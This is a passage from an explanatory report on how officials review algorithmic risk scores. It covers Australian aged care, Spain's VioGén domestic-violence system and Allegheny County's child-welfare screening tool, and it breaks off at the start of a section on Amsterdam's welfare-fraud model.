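Under the government's plan, only a few officials could change a result, which helps with consistency and cost. But those officials will not have met the applicant, and the assessor who has must persuade a delegate to refer the case to them. Much will depend on how the department defines "exceptional". If it measures success by how few cases it receives, delegates will soon learn not to refer them. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people challenge decisions, called the plan "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and the appeal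 rights clarified.

In late November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. In its interim report, the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and for premature admissions to hospitals and residential homes, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil, a medical doctor, adds that the power to override would not fix the scoring. An assessor with a full day of telephone interviews may well accept a level that looks plausible, and police officers in Spain rarely change the risk score in domestic-violence cases, although they can.

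The government has also commissioned an independent review of the funding levels and priority categories, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could measure the error rate, which neither the department nor the Ombudsman has done. For example, experienced clinicians could reassess a random sample of applicants in person without seeing the algorithm's level. Two clinicians would need to see each applicant, because the department's case for barring staff from changing the result depends on how often staff would disagree with each other.

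## Spain's domestic-violence risk scores: police can change a score but seldom do

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, a police officer fills in a form, and a program called VioGén assigns the case a risk level before she leaves the station. That level determines how much protection the police must provide. Unlike Australian aged-care assessors, who cannot raise an algorithm's result they think is too low, Spanish police officers can raise the risk level, but they reportedly do so in only about one case in twenty.

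Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 they had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which contains the current protocol. The program uses a statistical formula with fixed weights. The protocol states that the formula involves no machine learning and that the cut-offs between risk levels do not change with use.

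### From the police interview to a level of protection

The officer, never the victim, completes the form and is supposed to check the victim's account against witnesses, relatives, documents and police records. The version police adopted in 2019 had 35 indicators, according to the English edition of *VioGén Adversarial Audit* (2024) by Eticas, a Spanish organization that examines algorithms. The indicators included whether the man had used a weapon, whether he had threatened suicide and whether the woman had said she wanted to leave him. The program gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weights of those present and compares the total with the cut-offs. Since 2019 a second formula has estimated the risk of homicide. It can raise the risk level and can trigger a notice to the judge and prosecutor that the case is of "special relevance".

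There are now four risk levels, each with mandatory measures. The case numbers below come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

| Level | Active cases, 31 October 2025 | Examples of what police must do | Deadline for each routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | Contact the woman in person or by telephone; give safety advice | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
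| Medium | 14,753 | Make occasional random checks at her home, her workplace and her children's school | 30 days |
| High | 988 | Watch the man's movements often and at random; ask prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | 23 | Protect her in person at all times; control his movements intensively | 72 hours |

The boundary between low and medium risk affects the most women. Police mainly keep in touch with a woman at low risk and give her advice. If her risk is medium or higher, they start to check on the places where the man might find her.

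### Officers may raise a score but not lower it

Once the program has assigned a level, the officer may raise it if that seems necessary to protect the woman better, but may not lower it. The Ministerio del Interior protocol sets this rule for first and later assessments, and Eticas described the same rule in the previous version. A level can still fall if the officer redoes the form with better information, within 72 hours and before the file goes to court, or if a routine reassessment produces a lower result.

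The one-way rule makes sense because a victim may die if police don't send a patrol she needs, which is far worse than wasting police time on an unnecessary one. The rule also prevents an overworked unit from lowering scores to reduce its workload.

A second restriction has received less attention. The protocol lets officers raise the first score on the basis of signs that the form's indicators do not reflect. Suppose an officer has ticked the boxes for a weapon and a death threat, but the program returns "low" and the officer finds this absurd. On a strict reading, the officer has no grounds to raise the level, because the form already includes both facts. *Spain* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2025) notes that the ministry does not disclose the weights, so the officer also cannot check how much those facts counted. Perhaps few supervisors would enforce such a strict reading, but the protocol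 does not clearly allow officers to raise a score because they think the formula gave too little weight to facts already on the form.

### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

The usual evidence that police defer to VioGén is that they leave 95 percent of its scores unchanged. Eticas traces this figure to a 2014 study, as does AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Officials gave about the same figure to The New York Times for a 2024 investigation that The Star reprinted. Either the rate barely changed in ten years or the officials were repeating the old number. Eticas' original Spanish text, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), at one point gives the figure as 95 percent of *officers*, which is a different claim because a small group of officers could be making most of the changes.

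Even an exact, recent override rate would not show whether the officers' checks work or how accurate the original scores were. For example, two systems might each score 1,000 cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores before review | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong scores that reviewers correct | 30 | 45 |
| Correct scores that reviewers make wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Scores changed in total | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
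| Wrong scores after review | 90 | 10 |

Suppose reviewers in two systems, A and B, each check 1,000 scores and accept 95 percent of them. In system A, they miss 70 of the 100 errors, and 20 of their 50 changes make the score worse. In system B, they miss 5 of the 50 errors, and 45 of their 50 changes are right. Spain's 95 percent acceptance rate is consistent with either system, so critics who conclude from it that the police are rubber-stamping scores, and officials who find it reassuring, are assuming which one Spain resembles.

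The ministry could help settle this by publishing what happened to women after officers raised their risk level. If women whom officers moved from low to medium were later attacked again about as often as women whom the program had rated medium, the officers had probably noticed a real danger. The comparison would be reasonably fair because both groups would have been entitled to the same protection.

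### What Eticas could examine from outside

Eticas approached the ministry in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit with access to the system. The ministry never accepted, so Eticas audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. They interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén and two representatives of the foundation, surveyed seven lawyers, and analyzed public records of 126 women whose partners or former partners had killed them after a police report.

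More than 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to the hospital. Thirty-five percent said that nobody had told them their risk level, so if the police had rated them low-risk, they could not point out what the police had missed. (The online summary, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, instead says that only 35 percent knew their level.)

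These interviews are good reason to worry about the answers that go into the formula, but the women came from one foundation's network in four regions and may not be typical. Eticas interviewed no police officers, so it could not establish why they accept scores. It also did not have the scores of the 126 women who died. It counted a case as a false negative if the woman had reported the man and received no protection, so its count combines errors by the program with decisions by police and judges.

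The online summary also goes further than the audit when it says that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the authorities can afford. The audit reports that the designers chose the cut-offs partly to keep the groups in proportion to police resources. Even so, this is troubling, because staffing helped to define who counts as medium risk. But the cut-offs are fixed, so a later budget cut would reduce the protection that comes with each score without changing the scores.

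### Accuracy and the 55 women with low scores

The main published measure of VioGén's accuracy comes from a 2017 study by Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system, and his team. They reported an "area under the curve" of between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch. This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who is not; chance would give 0.5. The formula ranks about one such pair in three wrongly at the lower figure, and one in five at the higher. This is useful for deciding whom to visit first, but it leaves many errors for officers to catch.

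Later attacks are an imperfect test of the scores because police act on them. If police protect a woman at high risk and she isn't attacked, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Women may also stop reporting attacks if the police did little the first time. The Star reports ministry figures showing that about 8 percent of women at "negligible" risk and 14 percent of those at "low" risk reported further harm. The rate was higher at the higher risk level, as it should be, but 14 percent is a lot for a category called "low".

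The best-known figure comes from The Times, which found the risk levels of 98 murdered women in reports that a Spanish judicial agency issued between 2010 and 2022. Of these women, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. Whether the formula did worse than chance depends on the share of all scored women who were at those levels. If the program had assigned levels at random and put 89 percent of women in the bottom two, about 87 of the 98 victims would have been at those levels, rather than 55.

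The bottom two risk levels held 94 percent of active cases in 2015, 89 percent in 2019 and 87 percent in 2021, according to figures in the Eticas audit. The Star gives 83 percent for 2024. Women with higher scores accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths. If they made up 11 percent of cases, as in 2019, their homicide rate was roughly six times that of women with lower scores. If they made up 17 percent, as in 2024, it was nearly four times. The levels therefore contain information about who is in mortal danger.

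This estimate is rough. The shares describe all active cases on a given date, including women whose level had fallen after quiet months. The share at the first assessment may have been smaller, which would reduce the ratio. Protection for women with higher scores may also have prevented some killings, in which case the formula identified danger better than the ratio suggests. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It has declined to release the scores of all 247 women who were assessed and later killed between 2007 and 2024. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) mistakenly gives the figure as 55 out of 247, which would make the system look much better than the evidence allows.

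According to a leaked 2014 judicial document described by AlgorithmWatch, 14 of the 15 women killed that year after reporting their aggressor had a low or non-specific VioGén risk level. That is 93 percent, almost the same as the share of all active cases at those levels a year later, so the scores did no better than chance. Fifteen deaths are too few to prove much, but they give reason to doubt that the early versions could predict homicide at all.

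Homicide is very hard to predict because it is rare. The ministry says that about three in 10,000 women who reported violence were later killed. Eticas reports that the homicide formula had a specificity of 0.60, meaning that it correctly cleared 60 percent of women whose partners did not go on to kill them. Applied to 10,000 women, it would flag about 4,000, of whom at most three would later be killed. The ministry now limits the special-relevance notice to cases at medium risk or above, which reduces the number of notices but means that a woman with a low score gets none.

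The 55 deaths are still unacceptable. Most of the murdered women were at the lower risk levels because nearly all women assessed are. To prevent killings, police have to identify some of the women in danger at those levels, which is why they have the power to raise a score.

### Why officers leave scores alone

Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Police wrote in a report that she was tired and wanted to go home, according to The Star. Neighbors who had heard her screams told the Times that nobody interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death. An officer with more time might have found the missing facts, which would have improved the answers on the form and might have given the officer a reason to raise the risk level.

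Officers have little time for each case. The number of active cases doubled from about 52,000 in 2015 to 104,770 in October 2025. A commander told the Times that about 20 new cases arrive in Seville every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer works with more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research from 2020 suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload, though it had no data on how this affected women.

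Raising a score also creates work. Suppose an officer is responsible for 100 women at low risk without court measures. Reassessing each of them every 90 days takes about 400 assessments a year. If they were all at medium risk, with a 30-day deadline, it would take about 1,200, not counting patrols past their homes. If the required measures are more than the unit can manage, the officer must notify superiors and record the problem. No rule punishes an officer for raising a score, but the officer and close colleagues do much of the extra work.

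Many officers also lack the training to disagree with confidence. AlgorithmWatch reports that the 2004 law behind VioGén planned for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, but austerity after 2008 cut them back sharply. In 2017 the Guardia Civil, which polices rural Spain, had 654 specialists in crimes against women and children, fewer than one per station. A young officer may reasonably trust a national formula over their own judgment about domestic violence. That deference is sensible in most cases, but it can turn into automation bias.

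Officers can accept a score without justifying it, but to raise it they need a reason that the form does not already cover. Eticas recommends that officers add a written professional opinion to every score. This would help by making it as much work to agree with a score as to disagree, but officers with 100 cases might soon paste the same sentence into each one.

Concern about blame may also discourage officers from raising a score. If an officer accepts a "low" score and the man attacks again, the officer can point to a completed form and an official result. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report that covered VioGén, told the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility for assessing the situation. If the officer instead raises the score, but the unit lacks the staff to act on it and the man attacks, the file shows that the police recognized the danger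 and did not stop it. Because officers can raise scores but not lower them, none can be blamed for lowering one before a murder. But an officer who raises a score may still be embarrassed at having requested patrols that proved unnecessary or never came.

This account of blame is an inference from the rules and from what a few people told reporters. Another critic, the researcher Ujué Agudo, expects the opposite, that the system will be credited with successes while failures are put down to human error. Both could be right at different times, since a score may reassure officers when they make the decision but fail to protect them in a later inquiry. The protocol names police personnel as the decision-makers, although they did not design the formula or set their own caseloads. This could make them a "moral crumple zone", meaning people who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

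In at least one case, a court held the state liable for failing to assess a woman's risk adequately and protect her. Stefany González Escarraman reported her husband in 2016 for punching and choking her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and her family won the judgment against the state in 2020. The judge was supposed to be an independent check on the police assessment, but partly relied on the same score. Officers who leave a wrong score in place may therefore be unable to count on the court to look at the case afresh.

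### What VioGén 2 changed

The ministry replaced the technical platform in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). It announced a wider overhaul in January 2025, and the new police protocol took effect on 30 June. Although the changes came after the Times investigation, officials described them as a long-planned update.

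The most visible change was the removal of the lowest risk level, "unappreciated". According to the protocol, some women at this level later suffered serious attacks. Police must also enter more information and mark as few answers as possible "don't know".

Other changes give reviewers more information and time. Officers can now see that a case was once of special relevance, even if the latest assessment does not flag it. After a special-relevance warning in a medium- or high-risk case, police must wait at least seven days before the first follow-up assessment, so that the risk level does not fall sharply while the danger is greatest. They must supervise certain cases, including those with a recent score of medium or above, for at least three months before closing them. They must also tell each woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it. If they do, she can act as a second reviewer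 who knows the man better than any officer does.

After the overhaul, officers can still only raise a score, and the ministry had not published further technical details of the new formula by August 2025, according to the Blavatnik School. A requirement to collect more information could also leave busy officers less time to think about the result.

Few results have been published for VioGén 2. In November 2024, about 85 percent of women with active cases were in the lowest two risk levels, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). In October 2025, Ministerio del Interior figures put 85 percent in the single low level that remained. Removing the "unappreciated" level therefore seems to have moved women into "low" without moving many into "medium". These figures do not show how often officers raised scores or how many women were attacked again,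 and Sanz Gallardo, writing in 2026, still relied on the old 95 percent figure. It is too early to say that VioGén 2 protects women better or that officers question its scores more often.

### Does VioGén do better than officers on their own?

Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who advises the program, told the Times that before VioGén, investigations depended on "the experience of the policeman". Its standard form requires even inexperienced officers to ask about suicide threats and jealousy, which might otherwise not come up. The system also gives police across most of the country a common record and a schedule for checking on women after the first crisis.

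Some of Eticas' own interviews support this argument. One woman said that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in another city took it, and VioGén rated her risk as high. A second woman waited at a station until the shift changed because the first officer had called her a liar. Without VioGén, the assessment of such women's risk would depend entirely on the officer they happened to meet. With it, a prejudiced officer cannot lower the result, although they can still refuse to open a case or fill in the form badly.

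Defenders also cite government figures showing that repeat attacks fell from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent after 2007. López Ossorio told the Times that without VioGén there would be more homicides and more violence. He may well be right, but the decline does not prove it, because police protection, courts and public attitudes also changed over those years. The rate of repeat attacks would also fall if more women with less dangerous partners came forward, even if nobody were safer. There is no proper control group, because withholding the system from some women would be hard to justify. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, called VioGén "among the best things available" in 2020, but told the Times four years later that its effectiveness remained unclear.

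The critics mostly want to improve the system, not abolish it. Victims' groups have asked for trained specialists to conduct the interviews, and one case suggests why. Luz, a woman from a southern village, received several low scores because she was ashamed and afraid to tell everything to police officers she knew personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and the police guarded her around the clock.

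Agudo suggests that officers record their own decision before they see the program's. This would reduce anchoring and also produce a direct comparison between the formula's and the officers' judgments of the same women, which the ministry has not published in nearly twenty years of using VioGén.

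## Child-abuse reports in Allegheny County: staff who departed from wrong scores

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected neglect the county will investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has given them risk scores. In the tool's first 17 months, staff declined to investigate about a third of the cases it flagged most strongly. By comparison, police in Spain reportedly change only one score in twenty. During those 17 months, a technical fault made the AFST display some wrong scores. Researchers found that staff departed from the wrong scores more often than from the right ones, most clearly when the displayed score was too low.

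### From a hotline call to a default decision

The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. State law requires it to investigate every allegation of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. It has discretion over the rest, mostly allegations of neglect, which make up about four in five reports. The AFST affects decisions only on these discretionary reports.

A call screener questions the caller, identifies the people in the household and looks them up in the county's data warehouse, which holds records such as arrests and earlier child-welfare cases. The screener then runs the AFST, which draws on hundreds of items from the same warehouse. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. If the report concerns several children, the highest score counts. The developers fitted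 the model to nearly 77,000 past reports, and researchers class it as machine learning.

*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes how the county's Department of Human Services uses high and low scores to set default decisions. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software sets the default to "investigate". If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it sets the default to "dismiss". In both cases, the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of a number. A supervisor makes the final decision in every case and may depart from the default.

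The rules for high scores were slightly different in 2016 and 2017. A removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a screener could dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval, which supervisors often gave.

### What staff did when the score was wrong

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analyzed 11,802 discretionary reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that began before the county introduced the tool. Some scores were wrong because some live database queries returned zero when a family did have a record, so a parent with a long history could look like a parent with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score shown on the screen with the score the model gave when the county later reran it on corrected data. Most differences were small, but some were large enough to add or remove a mandatory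 flag.

| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All discretionary reports, before and after the tool's introduction | About 45% |
| Mandatory flag on the screen | 66% |
| Mandatory flag on the screen, but the corrected score did not justify it | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, corrected score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, corrected score the same or lower | About 30% |

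Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. When the corrected score called for a mandatory flag, they investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff often found danger when scores were too low, but they did less well at sparing families an investigation when scores were too high. They investigated most of the wrongly flagged cases, though some of these may have warranted it, since a family with a corrected score of 17 only just missed the cutoff. The 66 percent also includes the wrongly flagged cases, so the investigation rates for correctly and wrongly flagged cases differed by more than nine points. Below the top of the scale, staff investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as those with correct scores.

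Staff did take the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that the corrected score would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The overall investigation rate hardly changed, so they were choosing different families, and their choices followed the score more closely.

### Departing from a wrong score is not the same as being right

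A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the model's corrected score. The corrected score may also be wrong about a child, so staff who moved toward it did not necessarily make a better decision.

Staff could have departed from wrong scores without suspecting a fault. The fault affected the data that reached the tool, but screeners could still read the family's true history in the warehouse, so a careful screener could rely on that history and give the score little weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Case-by-case review apparently reduced the harm from bad data without revealing that the data were bad. Detecting such faults is a job for institutional oversight.

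The later recalculation may also make the staff's decisions look better than they were. Some of the data changed because the case had developed, for example when the county identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. An investigation could have uncovered such facts and so raised the corrected score. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered these changes unlikely to affect scores as much as the false zeros did.

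Investigators' findings are better evidence that staff were right. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. According to the county, investigators never see the score, so their judgment is a partly independent check, and it suggests that staff were picking out families who needed help or supervision.

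But investigators visit only the families that staff send them to. Of 100 families with a false mandatory flag, staff would refer 57 for investigation and dismiss 43. The county would learn of neglect in one of those 43 homes only if somebody made another report. The model predicts removal from home, which is also an imperfect measure because it records what the agency and a judge decided, not whether neglect took place. The study therefore supports the conclusion that staff can offset faulty input data, especially when the data hides risk, but it does not establish that staff predict harm better than a properly working model.

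### What screeners knew that the model did not

A reviewer can correct a system's error only with information that does not contain the same error. Screeners in Allegheny County had two such sources, the original records and the call. Spanish officers, by contrast, mostly give the formula the same facts they would base their own judgment on.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched staff at work and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. In one case, the score seemed high because the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another, the tool gave a low score, but staff chose to investigate because the caller had described worrying behavior by a visiting relative about whom the tool had no data. Screeners also tried to work out why a family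 had so many previous reports. A long list might reflect repeated neglect, or two parents in a custody dispute who kept reporting each other.

The second version of the tool, from November 2018, does use the allegation, but only as a broad category such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict". The screener hears the whole story and can ask questions.

A screener's explanation for a family's history can also be wrong. One who attributes a series of reports to a custody dispute may overlook a neglected child. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of staff discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool relied too much on history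 and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. These criticisms apply to almost any score, so a screener can make them sincerely and still be wrong about the family.

Independent judgment may also depend on experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that the staff in their study had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and asked whether later recruits would do as well. Lingwei Cheng found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. Newcomers may make better use of the tool, but they may also be more likely to follow a wrong score. At least four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the AFST.

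It would help if screeners formed a view before seeing the score, but it is unclear whether they did. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a screener who makes a recommendation and then runs the tool. But Kawakami and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, describe a screener who considers the score, among other things, when making the recommendation.

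### Pressure to agree, and little feedback

Staff knew much more about the families than about the tool. Kawakami and colleagues found that most staff could not say which data the tool used or how it weighted the data. Withholding this information was partly deliberate, because the designers and managers feared that staff who understood the tool would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

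Screeners therefore taught themselves. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising results across the office, and ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were right, but several screeners wrongly believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when additional children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 although nothing in the case seemed to have changed. Some staff came to regard the tool as unreliable.

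Staff also felt pressure to agree with the score. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody had told staff of a limit on overrides, but some believed they had exceeded an unspoken one, and a supervisor remarked that "someone's watching". Each override also required a written explanation. The designers meant this to prompt reflection, but staff considered it a chore. Some admitted they occasionally sent a family for investigation against their own judgment. The investigators who had to visit these families complained, and supervisors struggled to explain the decisions because investigators were not allowed to see the score.

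Managers have good reason to track overrides, since a screener who dismisses every high score may be endangering children. But a count does not show which overrides were right, and staff got little help in working that out. When screeners sent comments about doubtful scores, they often heard nothing or received an explanation of why the score was right. Some gave up commenting. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that even before the AFST, screeners did not learn how their cases turned out. In April 2024 the county still listed tailored feedback on overrides among its future tasks, along with a training module for new staff on how the tool works.

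Supervisors also had little time. The two whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions with the tool in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes. That may be enough to read a screener's report and notice a contradiction. A supervisor who needs more can send the report back, but then the next case has to wait.

### Racial disparities under the tool and under staff

About 13.5 percent of the county's residents are Black, but more than half of all reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the county had relied on the tool's scores alone between 2016 and 2018, investigating every child who scored 15 or more, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points. Under the decisions staff made with the tool, it was 9 points.

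The county then told the researchers that their dataset contained errors, such as several identity numbers for one child, and sent a corrected version. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
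|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result still holds. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the AFST to work without people. The hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of 58 percent of children, while staff chose to investigate fewer than half. But the choice of cutoff does not explain the result. The corrected figures imply a gap of 13.9 points with a cutoff of 10, and 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the mandatory cases, both well above the gap under staff decisions.

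The researchers also had to withdraw their finding that the tool alone predicted its target outcomes more accurately than staff did. The tool led by 51.0 to 46.5 percent in the original data, but staff led slightly, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent, in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because the children's needs may differ. Nobody can tell from this evidence how many of the staff's departures from the tool were correct.

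Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using records from 2010 to 2020. They found that the AFST reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. Most of the change occurred among high-risk reports, where the default applies. This is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, because the tool would produce a wide gap if used alone but may still help staff to be more consistent. Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated errors from later removals, which are an imperfect measure of harm. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, led the tool's development.

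The county has sometimes overstated such results. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), the county's summary of a study by Stanford researchers, reports that the racial gap in removals within six months fell by 100 percent. The summary marks statistically significant reductions with an asterisk, but it does not mark this one.

A randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado, provides firmer evidence that a score can help. Screeners had access to a similar tool for some reports but not others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports on the trial, also found that access reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. But only about 4 percent of the children in Larimer's system were Black, so the finding on disparities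 may not carry over to Pittsburgh.

### The county's defense and the disability complaints

County officials argue that staff made worse decisions without the tool. An older edition of Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page states that before 2016, staff dismissed 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The risk categories probably came from the model, in which case these figures measure how often staff disagreed with it, not how often they were wrong. The officials' argument about workload is stronger, because no screener can read hundreds of records for every person in every report. Erin Dalton, the department's director, said in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

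Critics object to what those records contain. A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the tool marked parents with disabilities as risky through their behavioral-health data, scored people by their associates and gave families no way to amend past data, according to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation. Families who use public services also leave more records than those who pay for private care. Putnam-Hornstein replied in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of considers parents' mental health and substance use. In the tool's 2018 version, a record of substance abuse slightly raised the score, while one of neurotic disorder slightly lowered it, Kawakami and colleagues report.

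Putnam-Hornstein also said that the tool is "advisory only". This answers the complaint only if staff can recognize when a disability has unfairly raised a score, but they cannot see what raised it. Parents are even less able to object. An ACLU lawyer told the ABA Journal that she knew of no agency that tells parents or their lawyers the score.

The county took Andrew and Lauren Hackney's seven-month-old daughter into custody in 2021, after a hospital had treated her for dehydration. Andrew had lasting effects from a stroke, and Lauren had an attention disorder. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If so, the caseworker had seen the score or heard about it, although the county's own rules barred the caseworker from seeing it. The case does not show that the tool caused the removal, because the AFST supports an earlier decision.

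Frank complained to the US Justice Department and says it opened a formal investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and no outcome appears to be public.

### The tool in 2026

The AFST remains in use. An October 2026 copy of the county's web page describes it in the present tense and mentions no replacement. Oregon dropped its own screening tool in 2022.

The favorable evidence on wrong scores is now about nine years old, and the county has since changed both the model and the screen staff see. The most important change is the default for low scores. In 2016 and 2017, staff were best at catching cases whose displayed score was too low. Today, if the tool wrongly gives a low score to a family whose children are all seven or older, the software sets the decision to "dismiss" by default. The screener has still heard the call and can read the records, but a supervisor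 must now act to start an investigation. Nobody has published a comparable study of how often supervisors do so when the score is wrong.

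## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a city that tested its system and stopped

Amsterdam's risk model, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019 and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it in 2023. The city examined the model by counting errors across whole groups of people, whereas staff in Allegheny County worked around wrong scores one report at a time, without knowing that a fault was producing them. Amsterdam could not rule out that Smart Check discriminated, and dropped it.

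The childcare benefits scandal, which became public in 2019 and also involved a risk-profiling algorithm, gave Dutch officials a recent reason for caution. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and pushed some families into poverty. The entire government resigned in 2021. These figures come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation of Smart Check by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

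### From an application to a home visit

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send a suspicious application to the city's enforcement department. Investigators there may request bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The investigation can delay payments. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

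The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 residents spared from debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. Preventing such debts was the main aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

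Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a fairly transparent type of machine-learning model. This type of model calculates how much each variable raises or lowers the score, so staff can see why an application scored high. Smart Check used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

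Three employees handled a flagged application before it could be refused, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register. The first checked whether the application was worth investigating. If it was, a second investigated and a third made the decision. They had training and written instructions on automation bias. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

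Under Dutch guidance, this arrangement probably kept Smart Check outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a letter to parliament, the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) describes the data protection authority's view that selecting people for a check is not an automated decision if a person meaningfully intervenes before any serious consequence. The authority reasons that a foreseeable, routine check does not usually affect anyone significantly, though an applicant visited at home by an investigator might disagree.

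### What the city did before the pilot

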